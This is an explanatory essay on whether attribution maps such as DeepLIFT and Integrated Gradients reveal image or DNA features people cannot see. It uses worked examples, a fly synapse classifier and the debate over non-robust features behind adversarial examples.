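# Whether attribution methods reveal features that people cannot see, and how such findings can be validated

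## What does it mean to say that an attribution map shows something people cannot see?

An attribution map is a picture laid over a neural network's input, with brighter spots marking the parts that contributed more to the output. People often use these maps to check whether a model's output has a sensible basis. Some researchers have also used them to look for properties of a cell, a retina or a stretch of DNA that the model uses but no expert had described.

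Nerve cells pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network to identify, from an electron microscope image, which of six neurotransmitters a synapse in the fruit fly brain releases. Human annotators cannot do this reliably for insects. The network classified 87% of single synapses correctly, and 94% of whole neurons when the classification was decided by a vote across the predictions for each neuron's synapses. The team then computed attribution maps, which marked small regions of the image, in some cases the gap between the two cells, as the parts that had determined the classification.

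The network in this example is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its builders supply many examples, each with a label (the correct class), and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. For a new image, the network produces one score per class, and the scores add up to one, for example 0.9 for one transmitter and a total of 0.1 for the other five. No person can identify the transmitter from the images, so the labels came from molecular methods, which can take weeks per cell type. Biologists had already used these methods to establish the transmitter of some cell types, and Eckstein and colleagues matched those types to cells in the microscope data.

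An input feature, in the narrow sense, is one element of the input, such as a pixel or a single letter of a DNA sequence. An attribution method scores each part of an input for its contribution to the model's output. An attribution map, which many authors call a saliency map or a heat map, shows those scores drawn over the input. For a very simple model, the scores are easy to find. If the output is 2*a* − 3*b*, and *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, then *a* contributed 8 and *b* contributed −3, for a total of 5. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of many others, so there is no single obvious way to divide up the output, and the many methods in use divide it differently.

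Scientists also use the word "feature" for a pattern or property, such as the brightness of the gap in a synapse. This wider sense matters for discovery, but a map does not show such features directly. High scores over the gap only mark a location, and a person still has to work out whether the classifier responds to the gap's brightness, width or texture. Because a discovery is a claim about a whole class of things and each map covers only one input, someone also has to compare many maps to find what they have in common.

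### Four claims in one

Someone who says that an attribution map reveals a feature people cannot see is making four claims: that the model uses the feature; that the feature is informative, meaning that it is statistically associated with the label in the data; that this information comes from the thing studied and not from how the data were collected; and that people do not perceive the feature.

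An attribution map can highlight a feature that the model does not use, even when the model is accurate. Suppose an agricultural station photographs a thousand grains from each of two wheat varieties that millers cannot tell apart, and trains a classifier that identifies the variety correctly nine times in ten. An attribution map highlights the crease that runs along the grain. The researchers blur the crease, then sharpen it, then replace it with the crease of a different grain, and the classifier's output hardly changes. This suggests that the model was not using the crease. If so, the map was not faithful, meaning that its high scores did not fall on what the model used.

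The map might instead mark the grey paper behind the grain. Darkening the paper changes the classifier's answers, so the model does use it. But the paper is equally bright, on average, behind both varieties, and anyone who guessed the variety from the paper alone would be right half the time, so the paper is not informative. The model uses it because the lamp varied over the day, and the paper helps correct the colour of the grain for the lamp. Such a feature is called a suppressor.

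The map might instead mark a faint speckle in the corners of the photograph. The speckle predicts the variety very well, even in photographs the researchers kept out of training. But a technician photographed one variety with an old camera and the other with a new one, and the old camera's sensor causes the speckle. The camera is a confounder, an outside cause that ties the feature to the label, so studying the speckle would teach researchers nothing about wheat.

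Finally, suppose the map marks the tuft of hairs at the tip of the grain. The hairs are longer in one variety, and photographs from ten other farms, taken with other cameras, confirm this. The difference is a real feature of the wheat, but it may already be known to a botanist who has sorted grains by their hairs for thirty years and whom nobody consulted.

Each of the four claims needs different evidence. To show that a model uses a feature, one changes the feature and observes the output. To show that the feature is informative, one measures it in many examples and compares it with the labels, without using the model. Showing where the information comes from requires data collected in another way or an experiment on the thing itself, and showing that people cannot see the feature requires testing people. An attribution map is direct evidence only of whether the model uses the feature, and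 only if the map is faithful.

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the mapping method later applied to the fly. It warns that such a method can at most identify a correlation between input features and labels, not a causal link. A map on its own does not establish even a correlation. In the wheat example, the model used the grey paper, so a faithful map would have marked it, although the grey paper had zero correlation with variety.

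In the fly, neurons that release the same transmitter might sit in the same part of the brain or descend from the same precursor cells, so the network could have picked up signs of location or ancestry rather than of the transmitter itself. Eckstein and colleagues therefore also trained networks on some brain regions and tested them on others, and did the same with lineages. Accuracy stayed high.

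### What "cannot see" covers

People fail to see things for different reasons, and a claim of discovery means something different in each case.

An undetectable feature is one that people fail to use even after being shown it and trained on it. The camera speckle might be undetectable, if it changes each pixel by less than the eye can register. An unnoticed feature is one that people had not used but can see once somebody points it out. The hairs on the wheat would be an unnoticed feature for a miller who had never looked at the tip of a grain. Either kind can be a real discovery. But people can start using an unnoticed feature themselves once they learn about it, perhaps without any computer, whereas they still need the model or some other instrument to use an undetectable one.

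When experts fail at a task, they may be unable to see the feature the network uses, or they may not have learned to use it. The fly network drew on a pool of some 200,000 synapses with known transmitters, and annotators who fail without comparable practice have shown only that they do not currently use the feature. Practice might help, because people can evidently learn cues of this general type. Eckstein and colleagues note that in larger animals, experts tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by eye, from the symmetry of the synapse or from how elongated the vesicles are (the small sacs that hold the transmitter).

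Some of the features that the fly maps revealed seem to be ones people could see but had not noticed. Synapses that release acetylcholine have a brighter gap than those that release GABA or glutamate, two of the other transmitters, and a person who knows this can at least compare the gaps. Tests on people would be needed to find out whether this is enough to identify the transmitter.

Another difference is harder to classify as visible or invisible. Vesicles at glutamate synapses are slightly larger than at GABA synapses, by less than the width of one pixel, and Eckstein and colleagues judge that such a small change would be nearly impossible to pick out in ordinary, unpaired images. They confirmed the difference by having annotators who did not know the predicted transmitter outline about 2,500 vesicles from the two kinds of synapse, and the sizes differed on average. People can see each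 vesicle and roughly how large it is, but the difference is too small to use by eye on a single image and can be detected only by measuring many vesicles.

The same can happen with many separate cues. Suppose an image contains 101 independent cues, each easy to see and each pointing to the right class 55% of the time. A person who relies on any one of them does barely better than chance, while a program that goes with the majority of all 101 is right about 84% of the time. (The gain is smaller if the cues tend to be wrong together.) Nobody could do this count by eye, even though every cue is visible. The program's accuracy comes from combining the cues, so it would be a mistake to say that it has found a single feature that people have missed. An attribution map would probably highlight the whole image faintly, which is accurate enough but doesn't give the reader a specific feature to name.

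### Why researchers want to know

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the internal workings of neural networks, that when an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed in some field of science, this suggests that the system represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Their clearest case is predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do by inspection. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has complained that these predictions have improved but the patterns behind them are often hard for people to understand, and so bring no biological insight.

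A model can outperform human tools without using any facts unknown to people. It can weigh familiar cues more exactly, as in the example of the 101 cues, or use incidental features of the data. Sharkey and colleagues themselves mention image models that recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the fisherman holding it up. This strategy differs from a person's and works on photographs of that sort, but it involves no knowledge of fish biology.

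Studying a model to learn about its subject is called "microscope AI", an idea that goes back to Chris Olah, who at the time led a team at OpenAI working to make neural networks understandable. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the idea, with the caution that the account is Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Researchers train a network to predict a body of data, do not let it act in the world, and inspect it to find out what it has learned. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. The ordinary product gives users translations, while the microscope version would give them access to all the knowledge of language that the product contains implicitly. Olah had earlier compared visualising a network to looking through a telescope. The viewer learns a little about the telescope and a great deal about the stars, unless the lens is scratched.

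Hubinger also reports Olah's conjecture that as models improve, their internal concepts become crisper and easier to understand, up to roughly human performance. Beyond that point the concepts may stay crisp but become "quite alien". If this is right, learning from models will be difficult where it is most attractive, because people will lack the vocabulary for the concepts worth learning. This is only a conjecture, and there is some evidence that people can learn superhuman concepts. Sharkey and colleagues include among their examples of microscope AI work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, and taught them to leading grandmasters. Since the grandmasters could learn these concepts, they were unnoticed rather than undetectable in the terms used here.

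In his chapter of the *AI4X Roadmap* by Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), Gianmarco Mengaldo lists the discovery of new knowledge among the purposes of explaining AI models in science, but he also warns of the risk of producing false knowledge. He says scientists commonly assume that the output of attribution methods is correct and reproducible without checking either, and seldom discuss causes. They can then end up with an explanation that is wrong even though it is plausible and stable.

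Researchers in AI safety also worry that people are badly placed to judge a model's outputs if they lack information the model has. By "what a model knows", these researchers mean information that training has stored in the network and that can affect what it does. Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, says people could evaluate a model's answers better if they understood what it knows about the world, and gives this as one reason to study the inside of networks. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability*, wanted auditors to be able to catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. In both cases, the person checking the model cannot work from a list of familiar features.

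Near the end of his post, Christiano added that the field lacked compelling examples of areas "where ML systems understand important things in ways we can't". A commenter asked whether he meant ways that people could not understand even in principle, and suggested the fly synapse network, then available as a preprint, as an example of a system doing a task that people do not know how to do. At the time, its makers suspected that the size or shape of the vesicles revealed the transmitter. The network is a poor example of something people cannot understand even in principle, because people could describe and measure the differences once somebody had found them. It is a reasonable example of a system doing a task that people did not know how to do, though recognizing a brighter gap and a slightly larger vesicle is a modest form of understanding.

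## How does DeepLIFT score input features?

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is an attribution method that compares a network's output on an input with its output on a reference input, and divides the difference among the input features. The user chooses the reference, for example an all-black picture. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) sets out the rules explained here, and *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version.

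### Why the gradient is not enough

An obvious way to score an input feature is to change it a little and see how much the output moves. For a very small change, the ratio of the output's change to the feature's change is the gradient. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, but it fails for a network as small as this one:

*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. When *a* and *b* can each be 0 or 1, *y* is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

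At *a* = *b* = 1, the bracket equals −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* is 1. A small change in either input leaves the bracket negative and *y* at 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing one input also leaves *y* at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Both procedures would therefore give *a* and *b* a score of zero, even though *y* would be 0 if both were removed. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation. It could easily arise in a picture of a cell, where several signs may indicate the same class and any one of them would be enough.

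### Dividing up the difference

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the reference, and records the value of every neuron both times. (A neuron here is any of the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output.) If a neuron has the value *t* on the input and *t*⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is Δ*t* = *t* − *t*⁰. The contributions *C* of the inputs must add up to the difference in the output, a requirement that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta:

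*C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂) + … + *C*(*x*ₙ) = Δ*t*

This leaves open how to divide the total. DeepLIFT works it out one step of the network at a time, using multipliers. The multiplier from *x* to *t* is the contribution of *x* divided by its own difference, *m* = *C*(*x*)/Δ*x*. It resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the reference to the input and not just a tiny step. Multipliers also obey a chain rule like the one for gradients. If *x* affects the output *z* through several intermediate neurons *y*ⱼ, then

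*m*(*x*→*z*) = Σⱼ *m*(*x*→*y*ⱼ) × *m*(*y*ⱼ→*z*)

A program can therefore compute every score in a single backward pass from the output to the input, multiplying along each route and adding the products.

Two rules supply the multipliers for single steps. Under the Linear rule, which covers weighted sums, the multiplier is simply the weight. The Rescale rule covers functions of one variable, such as the ReLU, and sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. (If the change in input is close to zero, the program uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by almost nothing.)

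For the small network above, let *u* = 1 − *a* − *b* and *h* = ReLU(*u*), so *y* = 1 − *h*. The reference is *a* = *b* = 0.

| Quantity | At the reference (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| *h* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *y* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from *a* to *u* is −1, the multiplier from *u* to *h* is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and the multiplier from *h* to *y* is −1. Their product is 0.5. Since *a* differs from its reference value by 1, its score is 0.5. The score of *b* is also 0.5, so the two scores add up to 1, which equals the rise in *y* from 0 to 1.

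If the reference is instead *a* = 1, *b* = 0, then *u* is 0, *h* is 0 and *y* is 1 at the reference. Moving to the input lowers *u* to −1 but changes neither *h* nor *y*, so the multiplier from *u* to *h* is zero and both inputs score zero. This is not an error, because there is no difference in output for DeepLIFT to divide up. The same happens with any reference in which *a* and *b* add up to 1 or more, including 0.5 for each, which might seem a neutral choice. Two users with the same network and input can therefore get different maps, one marking both inputs and the other blank, because they chose different references, so a blank area in a DeepLIFT map does not show that the network ignores that area.

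### Inputs that matter only together

The Rescale rule can mislead when two inputs matter only in combination. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, computed as *p* − ReLU(*p* − *q*), with zero as the reference for both. If *p* is 5 and *q* is 3, the output is 3. Under the Rescale rule, *p* contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and *q* receives the full 3, even though the output would be 0 if *p* were 0.

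RevealCancel, the third rule, treats the positive and negative influences on a neuron separately. In the example, the ReLU receives +5 from *p* and −3 from *q*. The effect of the +5 depends on whether the −3 is already there. On its own it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5, and after the −3 it raises it only from 0 to 2, so the rule takes the average, 3.5. Likewise, the −3 has no effect on its own and lowers the output from 5 to 2 after the +5, an average of −1.5. The total for *p* is then 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the total for *q* is also 1.5. In general, for a function *f* and positive and negative differences Δ*x*⁺ and Δ*x*⁻, the positive part of the change in output is

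Δ*y*⁺ = ½[*f*(*x*⁰ + Δ*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*⁰)] + ½[*f*(*x*⁰ + Δ*x*⁻ + Δ*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*⁰ + Δ*x*⁻)]

and the negative part follows by exchanging the signs.

The averaging comes from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each player with the average of what that player adds over all possible orders of joining the game. Computing exact Shapley values for a network requires trying every subset of the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), calls this generally infeasible for more than 20 features, and a small photograph has many thousands. RevealCancel averages over just two orders at each neuron, which requires little computation but gives only an approximation.

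The choice of rule can affect what a researcher finds when looking for an unknown feature. If a cell type were recognisable only from two signs together, a Rescale map could mark only one of them, and the researcher would describe half the feature. However, when a ReLU stays at zero because its inputs are only noise, RevealCancel may give scores to that noise, while Rescale passes no score back through the ReLU.

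The user must also decide which output to explain. A classifier's last step squeezes its raw scores into the range from 0 to 1, which can shrink contributions for no good reason. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, two inputs with references of zero feed one such output. If the first is 100 and the second is 0, the first scores 0.5. If both are 100, each scores only 0.25, because the output cannot rise any further and the two inputs must share the same total. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the raw score. With several classes, they also subtract each feature's average contribution across the classes, so that a pattern that raises every class's score equally scores zero.

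### DeepLIFT's relatives

Four other methods are common in studies of hidden features. In the formulas below, *S* is the raw score for a class, *x*ᵢ is one input feature, and *x*′ᵢ is its value in the reference.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature by its gradient:

*x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain multiplying the gradient by the input with the example of an investor whose final capital is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000. Multiplying by the input therefore measures contribution rather than sensitivity. It doesn't solve saturation, because the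 gradient is zero there and so is the product. Its scores can also jump. For a ReLU that responds only when *x* exceeds 10, the score goes from zero to slightly over 10 as *x* passes 10, although the output has barely risen above zero. DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero, gives *x* only the small amount by which it exceeds 10.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the reference to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's difference from its reference value:

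(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*, with the gradient taken at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)

In the small network with reference (0, 0), the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input scores 0.5, as with DeepLIFT.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron *j* divides its share *r*ⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

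*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ / (Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*x*ₖ + *b*ⱼ)] × *r*ⱼ

Here *w* stands for the weights and *b* for the bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. The ε-LRP variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero.

Guided Grad-CAM applies only to convolutional networks, in which small pattern detectors scan the image and each produces a coarse map *A*ₖ of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map in the last such layer by *α*ₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and adds them up (usually keeping only the positive part). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, by a finer map *B* from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU:

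(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)ᵢ × *B*ᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that discarding negative signals can hide features that count against a class.

Ancona and colleagues proved that several of these methods are variations on one formula. An ordinary gradient multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each route through the network. ε-LRP replaces each slope with the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z* of a function's output to its input, then multiplies the result by the input feature. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule replaces each slope with (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*′))/(*z* − *z*′), then multiplies the result by the feature's difference from reference. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. If such a network also has no biases and the reference is all zeros, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores too. The small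 network above has a bias, the 1 inside the bracket, which is why DeepLIFT and gradient times input could give different scores for it.

The link between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is based on experiments, not a proof. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar results on most of the networks they tried, and concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good and faster substitute. The methods diverged on a recurrent network. This type of network, used for text, multiplies the outputs of some neurons together, and DeepLIFT's contributions then no longer add up to the change in output. None of these results covers RevealCancel.

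Given these proofs, two methods' maps may agree because the methods are algebraically the same for that network. The second map then adds no evidence, although researchers sometimes run several methods and take agreement between the maps as confirmation.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of these formulas can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features, because a single number per feature cannot represent interactions. Their proof did not cover Guided Grad-CAM. In the small network, removing *a* alone does nothing, and removing both inputs lowers *y* by 1. Scores of 0.5 each would wrongly predict that removing *a* alone lowers *y* by 0.5.

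### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of new digits correctly, then used each attribution method to choose pixels whose removal should turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They ranked pixels by the score for the original digit minus the score for the target digit, and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. They then measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target over 1,000 images. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted it more than the other methods did, and Guided Backpropagation did poorly. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to Shrikumar and colleagues that saturation is uncommon on these digits. Replacing RevealCancel with the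 Rescale rule, however, made DeepLIFT's results worse.

The second test used planted features, which experimenters insert into the data so that they know the right answer. Certain proteins switch genes on or off by attaching to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random 200-letter DNA sequences and inserted motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. The network's three tasks were to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect the two together. A good attribution method should give the TAL1 motif a high score for the two tasks that involve TAL1 and a low score for the GATA1 task.

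Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 task. In the task that required both motifs, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes missed TAL1, a form of the same problem they have with the smaller of two numbers. RevealCancel corrected this. It worked best when used only in the final layers, with the Rescale rule in the earlier ones, because RevealCancel gave scores to noise in those earlier layers. Gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation tended to overrate accidental near-matches, such as CAGTTG in place of CAGATG.

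Neither experiment tested human perception. Anyone can read the digits, and biologists already knew the two motifs. The results are evidence that DeepLIFT can find what a network uses when the answer is known, at least in small networks and clean data. They don't show whether it finds the features a larger network uses in real photographs or real DNA, or whether any of those features would be new to people.

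### Choosing the reference

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes software for these methods, calls the reference value the only crucial setting in DeepLIFT apart from the choice of rule. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For the digits they used an all-black image, since black is the background. For DNA they used either the average frequency of each letter or a set of shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. Each reference limits which features the scores can reveal. For example, a shuffled copy contains the same letters as the original, so if a network relied only on how many Gs and Cs a sequence contains, its output would be the same for both, and the scores would add up to zero.

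An all-black reference is harder to justify for photographs. A black pixel has a difference from reference of zero, so DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give it a score of zero, even if the network identifies the class by a dark spot there. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan ran Integrated Gradients on a photograph of a baboon with two different references. With a black reference, the map emphasised the light parts of the animal. With a greyscale copy of the photograph, which differed from the original only in colour, the map emphasised the pink face and bottom. Someone who studied only one of these maps could misunderstand how the network recognises baboons.

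DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT, averages the scores over many references. This makes the result less dependent on any one unusual reference, but it still depends on which inputs are in the set. The fly synapse study instead compared each image with a counterfactual, an altered copy that the model assigns to another class.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no reference can suit every purpose, because scores have meaning only relative to a comparison. In their example, a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. With reference (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its reference value. Both results are correct for the comparison made. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any study relying on attribution scores state its reference and its other assumptions.

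Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, try to reduce the influence of a single arbitrary reference. They show that with Integrated Gradients, a strong model response anywhere on the straight line between the reference and the input can change the scores, even if it occurs far from the input. They call these effects shadows. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad spread of random inputs based on the statistics of the data and gradually narrows it around the input of interest, tracking the model's average output. This weakened the shadows but did not remove them. On 1,000 photographs and two networks, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they report. Reveal-IG still has a reference, which for images is a spread that draws every pixel independently, so it compares the input with something like television static. A researcher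 who wants to know what separates two classes of cell may need a different reference.

### Where, but not what

Even a faithful map with a sensible reference gives only locations, as with the gap in the fly synapses. Consider four pixels in a row with brightness values 1, 0, 1, 0, which form fine stripes. One network measures brightness by adding the four values. Another detects stripes by adding the first and third and subtracting the second and fourth. Both networks are linear, so all the formulas that Ancona and colleagues compared give the same scores for a given network and reference.

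| Network | Output for the stripes | Scores with a black reference | Scores with a mid-grey reference | Output for an all-white patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 4 |
| Stripes | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

With a black reference, the two maps are identical, although one network responds to brightness and the other to texture. With a mid-grey reference, the maps differ, but only a reader who already has these two possibilities in mind can use them to tell the networks apart. In a real image, a network could also be responding to colour, outline shape, the distance between two structures, or spatial frequency (how fine or coarse the detail is). The most direct way to tell the two networks apart is to change the image and run each network again, as shown in the last column.

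Xu and colleagues tried to add one of the missing properties, spatial frequency. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line from a reference with a series of blurred copies of the image. It begins with a copy so blurred that nothing is recognisable and sharpens it step by step. If *L* is the image at blur level *α* and *F* is the score for the class, each pixel's score is

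∫ (∂*F*/∂*L*) × (∂*L*/∂*α*) d*α*, from the strongest blur to none

Each level of blur removes detail below a certain size, so the level at which the score builds up indicates how fine the relevant detail is. For a photograph of a steel arch bridge, most of the score built up as the width of the blur shrank from about 6 to 3. For one of a Maltese dog, most of it built up as the width shrank from 3 to 0. The photographs frame dogs and bridges at similar sizes, so the difference probably reflects the fine detail needed to tell one breed from another.

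The fully blurred image serves as a reference, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as needing none. Blurring spreads light around an image and removes little of it, except at the edges, so if a network relied on overall brightness, the method would give that brightness almost no score. The method therefore suits shape and texture better than features like the brighter gap in the fly's acetylcholine synapses, at least where the difference extends over much of the image.

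The evidence that Blur Integrated Gradients produces more accurate maps is mixed. On retinal photographs from patients with diabetic eye disease, Integrated Gradients with a random-noise reference highlighted a bright spot caused by overexposure, and Blur Integrated Gradients did not. Xu and colleagues count this in favour of their method, but the network may have learned to use overexposure, in which case the map that marked the spot was the faithful one. In another case, they did test whether the network used the marked feature. Blur Integrated Gradients marked the label on a carton of eggnog, and the network classified similar containers without a label as water jugs.

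They also measured how well each map overlapped with regions that people had marked. Blur Integrated Gradients scored lower than two coarser methods on everyday photographs, and scored highest on one of three measures on the retina images. Because overlap measures agreement with human judgement, a map that correctly marked a feature people had missed would score worse for it.

Xu and colleagues also studied a network that labels sounds. For a violin recording, the higher frequencies counted towards the label "violin" and the lower ones against it, while the reverse was true for the label "music". An ordinary attribution map could also have shown this, because the network's input was a spectrogram, a picture of sound in which height stands for frequency, so each frequency had its own location. A researcher who suspects that a particular property matters can sometimes train a network on a version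 of the data in which that property has its own location too.

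## Do neural networks use image information that people miss?

Networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and race from an X-ray, which doctors cannot do by eye. This suggests that the networks use something people miss, but an attribution map alone cannot confirm it. In other experiments, researchers alter or remove part of the information in an image, then measure how well networks, and sometimes people, can still classify it. Much of this work dates from 2017 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, so its figures may not hold for current vision models.

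### Learning from labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a case in which a change too small to see made a network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many such errors arise because networks rely on faint patterns that do distinguish the classes, whereas researchers had mostly treated the errors as faults in the networks.

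Their definitions are easiest to state for two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, and it is useful if, on average over the images,

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* above zero

It is also robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change *δ* that the rules allow:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* above zero

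A non-robust feature helps predict an image's class, but small changes to the image can make it misleading. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is 0.01*y* plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where *y* is +1 or -1 depending on the class. The image looks like static. Averaging all the pixels shrinks the noise to 0.01, the same size as the signal, so the sign of the average gives the right class about 84% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 toward the wrong class cuts this to 16%, and nobody would notice the shift because it is only one fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation.

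The definition of non-robust features concerns the size of a change to the image and does not mention people. Ilyas and colleagues call these features incomprehensible to humans, which is plausible, but they did not test whether people could learn to use them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and ships, with 50,000 images for training. They first trained an ordinary network on it. Then they chose a target class *t* for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, for example that every cat becomes a deer and every deer a dog. Next they searched for the altered image *x*′ that the network most strongly assigned to the target, while keeping the change within a small limit *ε*:

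minimise *L*(*x*′, *t*), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *L* measures how far the network's output is from the target class. Finally, Ilyas and colleagues labeled the altered image as the target class. The altered cat still looks like a cat, so its new label, "deer", looks wrong, as do nearly all the labels in the new training set. They trained a new network from scratch on only these images and labels, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

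| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The lowest row is the strongest evidence because, under a fixed rule, the visible content of the training images consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from that content would label every cat in the test "deer" and score close to zero. To label real deer correctly, a network had to learn from the small changes, and whatever it learned from them also had to occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

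### The replies

The journal *Distill* published several replies, three of which address whether the new network had learned anything hidden. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only features he had shown to be robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the set with random targets, so some of that result came from robust features. It scored 6.81% on the fixed-rule set, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

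Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any image. He trained a network briefly, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test images, and had it label the training set. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, using those wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the second network partly copies the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that something like this happens but say that the second network learns features from the first one's labels. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the second may learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

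Green is a visible feature, so Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from nonsensical labels without any hidden information. But his explanation does not explain away the fixed-rule experiment. Even if the second network copied the first, what it copied worked on photographs that neither network had trained on, and it could not have come from the visible content.

The most damaging reply was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for image changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes made in the standard way fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his changes, the network trained on the changed images scored 2.5% on the correct labels and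 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content and ignored the changes. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network and reveal nothing about the images.

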